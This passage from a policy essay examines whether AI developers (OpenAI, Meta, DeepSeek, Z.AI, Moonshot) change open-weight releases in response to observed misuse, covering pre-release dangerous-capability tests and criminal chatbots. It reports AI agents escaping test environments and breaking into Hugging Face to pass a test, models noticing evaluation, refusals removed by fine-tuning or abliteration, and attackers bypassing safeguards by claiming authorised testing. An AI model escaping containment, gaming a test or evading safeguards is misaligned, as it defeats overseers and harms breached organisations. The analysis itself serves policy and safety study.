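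Meta can enforce its commercial terms much more easily. A cloud company that sells access to Muse Spark Open has to advertise it. The company also has revenue, American customers and a reputation to protect, so a letter from Meta's lawyers would probably be enough. A military laboratory has no reason to announce which models it runs. ChatBIT became known because its developers wrote a paper about it, and even then nearly five months passed before Reuters asked Meta for comment.

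## Decisions based on tests before release instead of observed misuse

Meta never attributed a change in Llama's licence to misuse. In April 2026 it withheld the weights of a new model, Muse Spark, partly for safety reasons. Its safety evidence came from its own tests rather than from anything people had done with Llama. OpenAI withheld GPT-3 in 2020 over misuse it expected, and it tested gpt-oss for dangerous abilities before releasing the weights in 2025. These are probably the largest decisions about weights that either company has made, and neither cited a case of observed misuse for any of them.

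### GPT-3 and access that OpenAI could withdraw

In May 2020, OpenAI published a paper describing GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest GPT-2. OpenAI did not publish the weights, and in June it began offering the model through an API.

In its announcement, OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access through an API instead of publishing the model. Sales would pay for its research. Few organisations could afford to run such a large model, so an API would bring it to smaller businesses. OpenAI could also respond to misuse more easily, since it could cut off a customer but could not recall a published model that turned out to have harmful uses. It promised to end access for anyone who used the API for harassment, spam or radicalisation.

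OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-2 had given it little reason to become stricter. In the GPT-3 paper, it reported that since the spring of 2019 it had found fewer people experimenting with misuse and nobody succeeding at it. A test in the same paper was less comforting, because readers asked to tell GPT-3's short news articles from human ones were right only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

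OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-3's weights has no visible link to observed misuse. OpenAI argued that it could not predict what people would do with the model and wanted to be able to change its mind. Commercial motives explain the decision at least as well. OpenAI listed revenue first among its reasons, had accepted a billion-dollar investment from Microsoft in 2019, and gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3 in September 2020.

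### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2 were gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which it released on 5 August 2025 after two delays. In June its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release to later in the summer because the research team had done something unexpected that he thought was worth the wait. In July he postponed it again for more safety tests, and pointed out that OpenAI could not withdraw the weights once they were released.

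In the most important test, OpenAI's researchers acted as a hostile expert might. They trained the larger model to stop refusing harmful requests, then tried to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they rewarded it for solving problems related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. They used OpenAI's own training methods and computers, which few attackers could match.

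The altered gpt-oss still did worse than o3, which OpenAI offered only as a hosted service. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which its safety policy requires extra safeguards. The altered model was perhaps slightly more capable in biology than other developers' open-weight models. OpenAI said that these results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss. It concluded that gpt-oss was not "substantially" more dangerous than models already available, as Özcan and colleagues put it.

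Özcan and colleagues call this standard a moving target, and they object that OpenAI applied it without outside oversight. The comparison with o3 sets a fixed limit, but the comparison with other open models sets one that can rise with each release. If developers could publish any model that scored up to three points above the best open one on a 100-point biology test, ten releases by different companies could raise the best score by 30 points, even though each release passed. Some of the models that raise the baseline may also have had no comparable test. According to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting evaluations like OpenAI's.

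OpenAI's testers had assumed that someone would strip out the refusals, so the hundreds of altered versions that followed the release were no surprise. The Apache 2.0 licence allows people to make such versions, so making one is not misuse in itself. OpenAI would have had new evidence only if people had used one to do more harm than it expected from the tests.

In October 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard, two open models fine-tuned from gpt-oss to sort content according to rules the user writes. A shopping site could use one to look for fake reviews. OpenAI presented them as an open version of a method it already used internally, and kept the permissive licence. It did not mention misuse of gpt-oss, so there is no visible link between that misuse and this release. The release is also a weak test of how OpenAI responds to misuse, because a developer has little to hold back in a tool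 for sorting content.

### What Meta found in Muse Spark

Meta launched Muse Spark, the model behind its assistant, Meta AI, on 8 April 2026. The same day, it announced a more rigorous version of its safety rules, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Under the framework, experts write threat scenarios that could lead to a catastrophe, such as a small group with modest skills succeeding at complex laboratory work. A model is "high risk" if it could contribute substantially to any scenario. Meta may then deploy it only once safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower".

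Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, describes two kinds of tests in chemistry and biology. The first measures skills that honest researchers also need, such as working out why a virology experiment failed. Muse Spark scored 49.7% on one such virology test, well above the expert baseline. Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model Meta had released a year earlier, scored 26.1%.

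A model that knows virology could not necessarily help someone make a weapon, so Meta worked with the British AI company Faculty on 44 further tasks about the obstacles that usually stop attackers. The tasks cover making and delivering chemical and biological agents, and operational matters such as planning and avoiding detection. The testers used a version of Muse Spark without the usual safety training and wrote prompts to get round the remaining refusals. They took up to ten answers to each task, and another AI model marked them against a list of points written by experts. Meta called the answers "possibly enabling" if they earned at least half the points on average, and "likely enabling" if they earned at least 70%.

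Meta gave the same tasks to three open-weight models, which it did not name. The table shows the number of tasks on which each model reached the 50% line, excluding tasks that model C refused.

| Tasks | Muse Spark | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 13 |
| Biological threats | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 4 of 14 |
| Operational execution | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 8 of 13 | 2 of 6 |

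Meta rated Muse Spark without safeguards as high risk because it could not rule out that the model would contribute substantially to an attack. This standard is cautious because it does not require Meta to show that the model would help an attacker.

There are several reasons to doubt the scores. Meta acknowledges that experts disagreed about how to design the tasks and what score would count as real help. The model also worked without internet access or documents, so an attacker who had both might get more out of it. Model A graded all the answers, including its own. If it favoured its own way of writing, the gap between it and Muse Spark was larger than the table shows.

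After Meta added its safeguards, the finished assistant refused 98% of harmful requests on a standard biosecurity test. Meta also set up systems to deter persistent abusers and track what people ask over long periods. With these measures in place, it judged the remaining risk to be moderate or lower.

That judgement holds only while Meta runs the model. Meta did not assess malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that users would not have the weights. Meta also tested a version without the usual safety training and rated it high risk. That version is a rough guide to what an outsider could make from a published copy.

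### Why Meta kept Muse Spark closed

In an interview with Bloomberg, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, linked the decision to withhold the weights to the test results, a reason Meta does not give in its account of the tests. He said the model had triggered "some high risk areas in the course of early training, particularly around bio risk", according to Telecomlive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*. He also said other laboratories were running into the same problem. Under Meta's framework, Wang approves each deployment and the board of directors generally oversees compliance.

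Neither Wang nor Meta's report on the tests mentions misuse of Llama. The residual-risk assessment was an obvious place for Meta to consider it, because under the framework that assessment includes "reported incidents from other relevant models". Meta cited no such incident in its chemical and biological assessment of Muse Spark. The decision to withhold the weights has a stated reason but no visible link to observed misuse.

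Meta was already moving away from open releases before it had these results. In a 2025 policy paper on superintelligence, Mark Zuckerberg signalled that the company might not publish its most advanced models, The Decoder reported. By April 2026 it also had strong commercial reasons to do so. The Llama models had received a "middling reaction", according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, called Muse Spark a bellwether for Zuckerberg's multibillion-dollar investment. Meta planned to offer an API to selected partners, which *Life After Llama* interpreted as an attempt to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers.

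Another developer might have released the model with the same test results. If Meta had asked whether Muse Spark was much more dangerous than what anyone could already download, model A's scores would have supported publishing it, at least in biology. Meta's general virology test supports the same conclusion. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, scored 41.6% and refused none of the virology questions that SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, had labelled as ones a model should refuse. An attacker could therefore have used Kimi more easily than Muse Spark, though possibly with worse results.

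Meta was already inclined to make this decision, but the tests gave it a good safety reason, and that reason was probably genuine. Meta had paid outside specialists and publicly rated its own product high risk, which a company looking for a pretext would hardly have needed to do.

### From Muse Spark to Muse Spark Open

Meta presented the closed release as a decision about one model. On launch day, Zuckerberg said the Muse family would include new open-source models, and Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark as Mark Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI Reset* also reported that Meta might open future versions.

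The hosted model has since become more capable. In the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026), Meta again rated the model high risk in chemistry and biology before safeguards, and it could no longer rule out the same rating in cybersecurity. Muse Spark 1.1 solved 92.9% of the hacking challenges in a test called Cybench, up from 65.4%. Meta again relied partly on refusals and partly on monitoring users.

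On 10 August Meta released Muse Glimmer, which is small enough to run on a laptop. According to Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*, Meta trained it by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the output of a larger one, in this case Muse Spark. Distillation passes on some of the larger model's skills, though a 30-billion-parameter model has less room for specialised knowledge. Meta also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2.

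Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October. It built the model on version 1.2 of Muse Spark and gave it further safety training for use outside Meta's own controls, according to Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), which cites the technology site SiliconANGLE. Mint says Meta added this training because people can modify open-weight models and run them independently. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta says the model met the thresholds its framework requires for release. It put detailed results in the model card and promised a full evaluation report soon.

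Meta released Muse Spark Open, a successor to a model that it had rated high risk without safeguards, but did not explain in its announcement how the risk fell enough to release it. Monitoring cannot have reduced the risk enough, because anyone with two Apple desktop computers can run the model with no company watching. The extra safety training would be enough only if outsiders could not remove it, and fine-tuning can usually undo refusal training. Meta did not say whether its testers tried to remove the training.

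Meta may instead have decided that Muse Spark Open added little to what was already available. By October people could download Kimi K3, which scored 85 on a programming test to Muse Spark Open's 76.4 in Meta's own comparison, Arab48 reported. Programming scores don't measure weapons capability, but Meta's framework calls for comparison with similar models, so this reasoning would fit its rules. It would also be close to the standard OpenAI applied to gpt-oss, and would share its weakness that each release makes the next one easier to justify.

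In the framework, Meta promises to promptly update a model's safety report when the model moves from a hosted service to an open release. Until the update appears, outsiders cannot tell whether Meta made the model safer, changed its assessment of conditions in the world, or interpreted its threshold more loosely.

Meta had several commercial reasons to publish. Nolan suggests that it wanted to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and to reassure investors. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) described the August announcement as another restart of a struggling strategy. Open weights also set Meta apart from its American competitors and gave it a political argument against its Chinese competitors.

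Zuckerberg argued for openness on safety grounds. In an essay accompanying Muse Glimmer, he warned against a few companies, institutions or governments controlling superintelligence, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). In September he called it "quite dangerous" that some labs train more advanced models without releasing them, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. He also acknowledged that Meta does some closed work.

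Meta's strongest model, Muse Wonder, is closed. Wang said that, for reasons of security and performance, Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, according to TechCentral.ie. A company might hold back its best model and publish an older one because it worries about dangerous capabilities, or because it wants to sell the best model and use the older one as advertising. These motives lead to different decisions only when the older model also has capabilities too dangerous to release, since a company worried about safety would then hold back both. Muse Spark Open may be such a case, so Meta's missing explanation matters more than usual.

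### Whether to rely on tests or on reports from the field

Developers have reason to test a model before release because, if they discover its dangers only after someone has used it to do harm, they can change only the next one. A developer might accept this for ordinary abuse, such as spam, and improve with each version, but the first evidence that a model is dangerous could also be a catastrophic biological attack.

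Waiting for evidence also works badly when the harm is rare. Suppose a published model creates either a 1% chance of a terrible attack each year or no chance at all, and both possibilities seem equally likely. The chance of two years without an attack is 100% if the model is not dangerous and about 98% (0.99 × 0.99) if it is. Two such years would therefore lower the probability that the model is dangerous only from 50% to about 49.5%. A developer can learn much more than that from tests before release, even crude ones.

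Tests have a different weakness, because people find only what they look for. OpenAI learned this with GPT-3. In 2022, it wrote that it had focused on the threat of disinformation campaigns, but had then caught hundreds of people misusing the model for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-played racist fantasies. It had either not anticipated these uses or not expected them to be so common.

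Meta similarly admits in its Muse Spark report that open-ended exploration may bring out "unknown unknowns that targeted evaluations might miss". It also left out some weapons-related tasks because they were not feasible to build within the project. The model's output further complicated testing by mentioning, in 19.8% of samples on public benchmarks and 2% on internal ones, that the model might be in a test. Meta found that this affected behaviour in three of the 20 evaluations it followed up, none of them about dangerous capabilities.

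Even a perfect test of a model's capabilities would not measure how many people will want to use them. Microsoft had forbidden impersonation when it published VibeVoice, but withdrew much of it within days after finding people using it in ways the company had not intended. A laboratory test could have confirmed that the voice cloning worked, but not how many people would want to use it.

Meta did test for some common abuses. Its cybersecurity threat scenarios include large-scale fraud and scams, and it tested Muse Spark on social engineering, which means manipulating people into handing over money or information. The model scored 57.3, against 54.0 for Kimi K2.5, and Meta concluded that the difference was not a step change. That is a reasonable conclusion about what Muse Spark adds to a scammer's options, but it doesn't predict how many scams people will attempt with the model.

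Tests before release and reports of misuse can't replace each other. Testing suits rare, severe harms because even one incident is unacceptable and skilled testers can try the steps an attacker would need. Reports are better for frequent harms, which soon appear in large numbers and which developers can often reduce by changing a feature or filter.

### What hosted services could teach the testers

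A developer that runs one model as a service and publishes another could see what people try on the service, then check whether the open model would help them do it. OpenAI could have done this before releasing gpt-oss, since it had run an API for five years, but its malicious fine-tuning tests measured what an expert attacker could achieve in biology and hacking. OpenAI did not present them as a response to abuse it had seen on its services.

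Meta has made a more explicit commitment in its framework, promising that its safety reports will include evidence of risks from earlier deployments, including trials with a small share of users. It tried early versions of Muse Spark on such a group before launch, and said its reports on future models would cover any relevant incidents from such trials.

Misuse observed on a hosted service is a biased sample. People who want help with something seriously illegal have good reason to avoid a service that keeps records and can close their accounts, and they may prefer an open model instead. A developer will therefore see mostly careless abusers on a hosted service, but can still discover unexpected kinds of abuse, as OpenAI did with GPT-3's API, and learn which tricks get past the model's refusals.

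Developers can act more easily on the kinds of abuse than on the tricks abusers use. For example, if a hosted service caught people using a model to write fake letters from landlords demanding that tenants pay rent into a new account, the developer could test its next model before release to see how convincingly it writes such letters and how often it refuses. If the letters were very good, the developer could warn banks and tenants' groups before publishing the weights.

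Meta had the chance to learn this way, because it hosted Muse Spark for six months before publishing Muse Spark Open. Its monitoring could have shown how many people asked for help with weapons, whether any persisted after refusals and what else they tried. In the October announcement, Meta cited its tests and extra safety training but did not mention what it had seen on the service.

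## Reported misuse with no visible effect on the next release

Since 2023, security companies have traced criminal chatbots and hacking campaigns to particular open-weight models. The best-documented cases involve GPT-J, Mixtral and DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek tightened its rules for publishing weights after the hacking reports, but cited research on dangerous capabilities as the reason. Other Chinese developers delayed, weakened or withheld a model in the second half of 2026, but none gave an attack as a reason.

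### Criminal chatbots on GPT-J and Mixtral

WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals, went on sale on the underground site Hack Forums in June 2023. Its creator had built it on GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model that EleutherAI published in 2021. Subscribers typically paid €60 to €100 a month, according to Simonovich (2025), in *Cato CTRL Threat Research*. On 8 August the journalist Brian Krebs named the man behind it, and its operators closed the service the same day, blaming media attention. GPT-J remained available to anyone who wanted to build a similar chatbot.

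Simonovich, of the security firm Cato Networks, later investigated two chatbots that used the WormGPT name on another forum, BreachForums. He got both to write a phishing email and a script for stealing login details, then tricked them into revealing their hidden instructions. One ran on Grok, which xAI hosts, through xAI's API. The other, advertised in October 2024, ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. This second chatbot's instructions were not to answer like the standard Mixtral model, and it disclosed technical settings that match Mixtral's design.

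A chatbot's description of itself can be wrong, but the operator had no obvious reason to plant a false name in instructions that customers were not supposed to see. Simonovich was less sure how the operator had altered Mixtral. He thought the operator had relied mainly on the instructions, probably with some fine-tuning on criminal material. The seller of the Grok version did not need the model's weights, and the Mixtral operator may not have needed them either, since he might have rented the model from a hosting company.

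The evidence of harm is weaker than the evidence about the models. The Mixtral chatbot's Telegram channel had about 7,500 members, but Simonovich identified no victims. The OECD nevertheless classes the harm as real and continuing in *Mainstream AI Models Hijacked for Cybercrime via WormGPT Variants* (2025), an entry in its database of AI incidents.

Simonovich mentions no reply from EleutherAI or Mistral, and he does not say whether he asked for one. GPT-J was two years old when WormGPT appeared, and Mixtral was about eighteen months old when he published his findings. Such long gaps make any effect on the next release hard to recognise, because the developer may have published several models in between. EleutherAI later helped show that filtering training data makes a model harder to adapt for harm, but it had good reasons to study that regardless of WormGPT. There is too little evidence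 to grade either case.

### Versions with the refusals removed

People who want a model that doesn't refuse requests rarely need to pay a forum seller. Özcan and colleagues report that Hugging Face hosts thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" versions of open-weight models. Abliteration edits a model's weights to suppress the internal pattern that produces refusals.

The number of these versions is a better measure of demand for unrestricted models than of misuse. A novelist, a security analyst and a fraudster might all download the same one. The page for Z.AI's GLM-5.3 lists three fine-tuned versions and 37 compressed ones, but not what people use them for. A developer can't tell from such counts whether anyone has been hurt.

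Abusers would not need an altered version for some purposes. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, assessed the previous model, GLM-5.2, in July 2026. It found that the safeguards were mixed and allowed the model to help develop working attacks on software. Z.AI said the next model would reject malicious requests while still supporting legitimate security testing, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. That change corresponds more closely to CAISI's test result than to any reported crime.

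### Hacking campaigns that used DeepSeek

The reports about DeepSeek are stronger because they identify attackers and victims. Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (August 2026) described Chinese state-affiliated groups that had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and to develop malware.

In October the security firm CrowdStrike described four more groups, which worked in Chinese, Russian, Indonesian, and a mixture of Spanish and English. Their targets between May and August included health care organisations in Argentina and government bodies in Brazil and Colombia. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), citing an article in WIRED, reports that the attackers mostly used Anthropic's Claude, along with DeepSeek's open-weight models. They often got past the safeguards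 by claiming that the work was authorised security testing.

CrowdStrike disclosed the largest campaign on 29 October in *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). VAPOR PANDA is CrowdStrike's name for a hacking group linked to China. ARTEX is a harness, meaning software that gives a language model tools such as a command line and splits a break-in into tasks for several AI agents. From 17 October the group used it against more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and American semiconductor and defence firms. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers broke into nine of them and continued working inside, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. A person directed the operation in Mandarin, and DeepSeek was the main model.

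It is unclear whether VAPOR PANDA ran DeepSeek on its own machines. CrowdStrike refers to "DeepSeek and another commercial LLM" (large language model), which may mean the group was paying for DeepSeek's hosted service. The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* also leaves this unclear. If the group used the hosted service, DeepSeek could have closed the account, and the campaign would be weak evidence about the danger of publishing weights. If it used downloaded weights, DeepSeek could respond only by changing its next model.

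### DeepSeek's new release rules

In December 2026, about five weeks after the VAPOR PANDA report, DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on systemic risk, its term for dangers with very wide consequences. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* sets out three levels. DeepSeek may publish the weights of a model weaker than the strongest open-weight model. If a model equals or beats the strongest open one but falls short of the best in the world, DeepSeek must analyse and reduce its dangers, test it without safeguards, explicitly approve the release and consider publishing in stages. DeepSeek must withhold the weights of a model among the world's best unless it can document a sufficient margin of safety.

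According to TechNode, DeepSeek assigns the level separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model that is unremarkable overall but excellent at hacking would therefore face the stricter rules.

The policy came after the reports and covers hacking, but the inferred link between them is weak. In IT之家's account, DeepSeek justifies the policy by citing a growing body of research on the dangers of advanced models and mentions no campaign. The policy's wording also suggests a legal motive, since "systemic risk" is the European Union AI Act's term for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models. DeepSeek published the document in the transparency section of its website. China's government had also been pressing developers on safety that autumn.

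The rules, as summarised, would also do little about the misuse that CrowdStrike found, because the three levels depend on how a model compares with its rivals. If DeepSeek's next model scored 70 on a hacking test and the best open-weight model scored 75, DeepSeek's model would fall into the lowest level for cyberattacks. DeepSeek could then publish it even if a security firm had traced another 200 attacks to the old model that same week. Other parts of the full policy may deal with reports of misuse.

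### Other Chinese developers that held something back

Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that several Chinese companies restricted their models' hacking ability in 2026. If any developer tightened a release and cited misuse as the reason, it is most likely one of these companies.

| Developer | Model | What it restricted | Public explanation |
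|---|---|---|---|
| Z.AI | GLM-5.3, August | Published the weights 11 days after the announcement and added a licence condition for the largest hosting companies | Hacking ability had grown faster than expected |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro, autumn | Removed hacking material from the training data | Did not want to extend the frontier of hacking ability |
| Tencent | Hy4, November | Reduced hacking functions | Its chief AI scientist expects models to become capable of real harm |
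| Alibaba | Flagship Qwen, autumn | Withheld the weights | None reported |

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would wait two weeks before publishing the weights so that it could test and strengthen its safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before.

Z.AI's reason was the model's hacking ability, which "developed faster than we expected" during later training, according to its page for the model, *GLM-5.3*. The model scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, compared with 24.4 for GLM-5.2. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities, so the company must have expected some improvement. It may have expected the model to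 get better at finding flaws and been surprised by how well it exploited them.

The licence changed too. GLM-5.2 came under the MIT licence, according to Forkast. noze's *GLM-5.3* explains that the new terms are almost the same, but a company with more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a Z.AI security review before selling access to the model. A hacker running the model on his own computer doesn't need a review. The condition applies to large cloud companies, which have the most staff to catch abusers. Z.AI alone decides what the review involves. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, kept the MIT licence and had almost five times as many downloads as GLM-5.3 by early September.

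Moonshot gave the most detail about its safeguard. It trained Kimi K3.1 Pro without material related to hacking and compared it with a similar unfiltered version. The filtered model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking test, and the unfiltered one scored 90.5%. The filtered model still beat its predecessor, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Moonshot planned to publish weights that were more capable at hacking than those already available, though less capable than they would have been without filtering.

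Ding and Anderson connect these restrictions with a draft export ban from China's Ministry of Commerce, which would cover AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure. The draft may explain why the companies were so eager to advertise their caution. It explains Moonshot's filtering less well, because the ministry published it only about a week before Moonshot's announcement. Preparing the data and training two versions must have taken longer, though Moonshot may have known the rules were coming. CrowdStrike's October reports were probably also too late to influence the training.

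Bloomberg's August report on DeepSeek could more plausibly have influenced Moonshot, since misuse of one company's model can alarm another. But Moonshot had a more direct warning when its own Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment run by the UK AI Security Institute. No company or government has said which of these mattered, so the link between Moonshot's filter and observed misuse is at most a weak inference.

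Alibaba went furthest by withholding its flagship's weights, but no report of the decision mentions misuse. The ministry's draft could also restrict overseas use of models it considers "world-leading", which is reason enough for caution. Alibaba may equally have wanted to sell its best model. It still published a smaller Qwen4 model in early December, which fits all of these explanations.

The closest thing to a stated link between misuse and a release decision comes from outside the model industry. The developer of ARTEX, known on GitHub as Autumn-27, withdrew the original code in October because people had misused it, according to Google's threat researchers. Copies and a commercial edition still circulate. ARTEX is a harness that can work with many models, so its withdrawal did not affect any model's weights. Among European developers, the closest case is Stability AI's filter on sexual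 images, where the founder cited the danger but no particular abuse.

### Why developers may not respond

A developer may not know that its model has been misused. CrowdStrike could identify the models that the four groups used only because all four had left their systems open on the public internet. Simonovich had to prompt a chatbot into revealing the name Mixtral. More careful abusers leave no such evidence. If security firms published when they told the developer and how it replied, outsiders could at least tell whether it didn't know or knew and didn't act. By November 2026, DeepSeek could no longer plausibly have been unaware, because its name had been in headlines for months.

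The developer may know about the misuse and consider it minor. Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group called the VAPOR PANDA campaign a warning shot from "skids", slang for unskilled hackers who use other people's tools. DeepSeek could also point out that the four groups in CrowdStrike's earlier report mostly used Claude, a closed model. Tests of Kimi K3 offer some support for this view. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that American and British government testers found that Kimi K3 achieved the most serious kind of break-in on none of 41 tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20.

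Those results are reassuring only about one model on one test. GLM-5.3 did better on the same benchmark a month later, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would speed up attacks. His company sells closed models, but the concern is reasonable. A developer that thinks misuse is minor could say so and explain why, as Meta did when it dismissed ChatBIT as the work of an outdated model. A better test of whether this explains its inaction is whether its response grows with the harm. If a company responds the same way to an attack on nine organisations as to one on nine hundred, it isn't holding back because it thinks the harm is minor.

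A third possibility is that the developer takes the misuse seriously but sees no point in holding back alone, because rivals would publish something as good and abusers would switch to it. DeepSeek has more or less written this reasoning into its policy, which applies the strictest conditions only to a model that would give abusers something new. A developer that reasons this way should be more cautious when it leads than when it trails. If DeepSeek published freely while behind Moonshot and then withheld a model that had overtaken Moonshot's, concern about rivals would explain the pattern better than indifference to misuse would.

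This reasoning can be correct for each company and still leave everyone worse off. Five developers with similar models could each decide that its own restraint was useless, although restraint by all five would have kept a capability out of circulation. The reasoning is also convenient for a company that wants to publish anyway. Security firms could help test whether abusers really do switch models by recording which ones the same group uses over time. ARTEX makes switching easy because it can connect to many services.

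Developers also have little legal reason to respond publicly to reports of misuse. In August 2026 the Trump administration told AI companies that it would not put open-weight models through voluntary safety tests, two people familiar with the discussions told Reuters, as published by Business Standard. China's draft export rules concern what a company may send abroad and, as reported, would not require it to explain what people did with its last model. A law requiring developers to reply publicly to serious incidents would be the best test of this explanation. If detailed replies appeared soon after it took effect, that would suggest developers could have given them earlier.

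Finally, a developer may respond without telling anyone. DeepSeek had evaluated its models for severe risks by September 2025 but had not published the results, according to a source in the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’*. Yet Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported that the company did not appear to have tested V3.2's safety before releasing it that December. Both accounts can be true, because outsiders would not know about tests that DeepSeek did not publish.

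Moonshot's filter shows how easily a private response could go unnoticed. Without the company's comparison of two versions, outsiders would have seen only that Kimi K3.1 Pro was better at hacking than Kimi K3, and might have concluded that Moonshot had done nothing. To detect the filter, they would need an unfiltered version or a record of what the developer removed. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives DeepSeek zero for disclosing how it acquires its training data, which is an easier question than what it filters out.

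These explanations can overlap. Ignorance is most plausible for GPT-J and Mixtral, because the seller was small and the models were old. Competition is the best-supported explanation for DeepSeek, given the published levels, although they do not show what the company thought of CrowdStrike's findings.

### When an open model helped the defenders

Reports of misuse can also encourage a developer to publish more. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), OpenAI later acknowledged that the attackers were its own models, which had escaped from a test environment and were looking for information that would help them pass the test. They were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model.

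Hugging Face had to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded actions to find out what the agents had done. It first sent the records to leading closed models through their APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which kept the stolen credentials in the records from leaving its systems. The analysis took hours, when it would usually have taken days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advises other companies to have a capable model ready to run on their own systems before they are attacked.

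CAISI had finished assessing GLM-5.2 about a week earlier and found that its safeguards let the model help with attacks. Hugging Face needed a model that would not refuse to discuss attacks. Explaining an attack is easier than building one, so CAISI's finding and Hugging Face's need concern different capabilities. But stricter refusals would probably have made the model less useful to Hugging Face, and a determined attacker could have removed them.

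Supporters of open models quickly took up the case. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, an opinion letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, used it to argue that a closed model had caused the harm and an open one had helped to repair it. Hugging Face wrote more cautiously that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it had passed its complaint on to the providers. The case shows the value of having some capable model to run privately, but it doesn't show that every new model should be open, because GLM-5.2 was already available and was sufficient.

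Z.AI had the most obvious reason to cite the episode in defence of publishing GLM-5.3. A month after the attack, it wrote on X that an open world "must also have an open shield", and it offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. The slogan fits what happened at Hugging Face, but Axios made that connection, not Z.AI. Z.AI had also published GLM-5.2 before the attack, so it did not need the episode as a reason to release weights.

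Moonshot argued that open-weight models help organisations inspect and secure their own software, including older systems that get little attention, but it gave no example in the reported remarks. Business Standard mentioned the Hugging Face attack in its article on Meta's release of Muse Glimmer, but the comments it quoted from Mark Zuckerberg were about competition with China and the concentration of power. No developer in these reports cites the defence of Hugging Face as a reason to publish a model.
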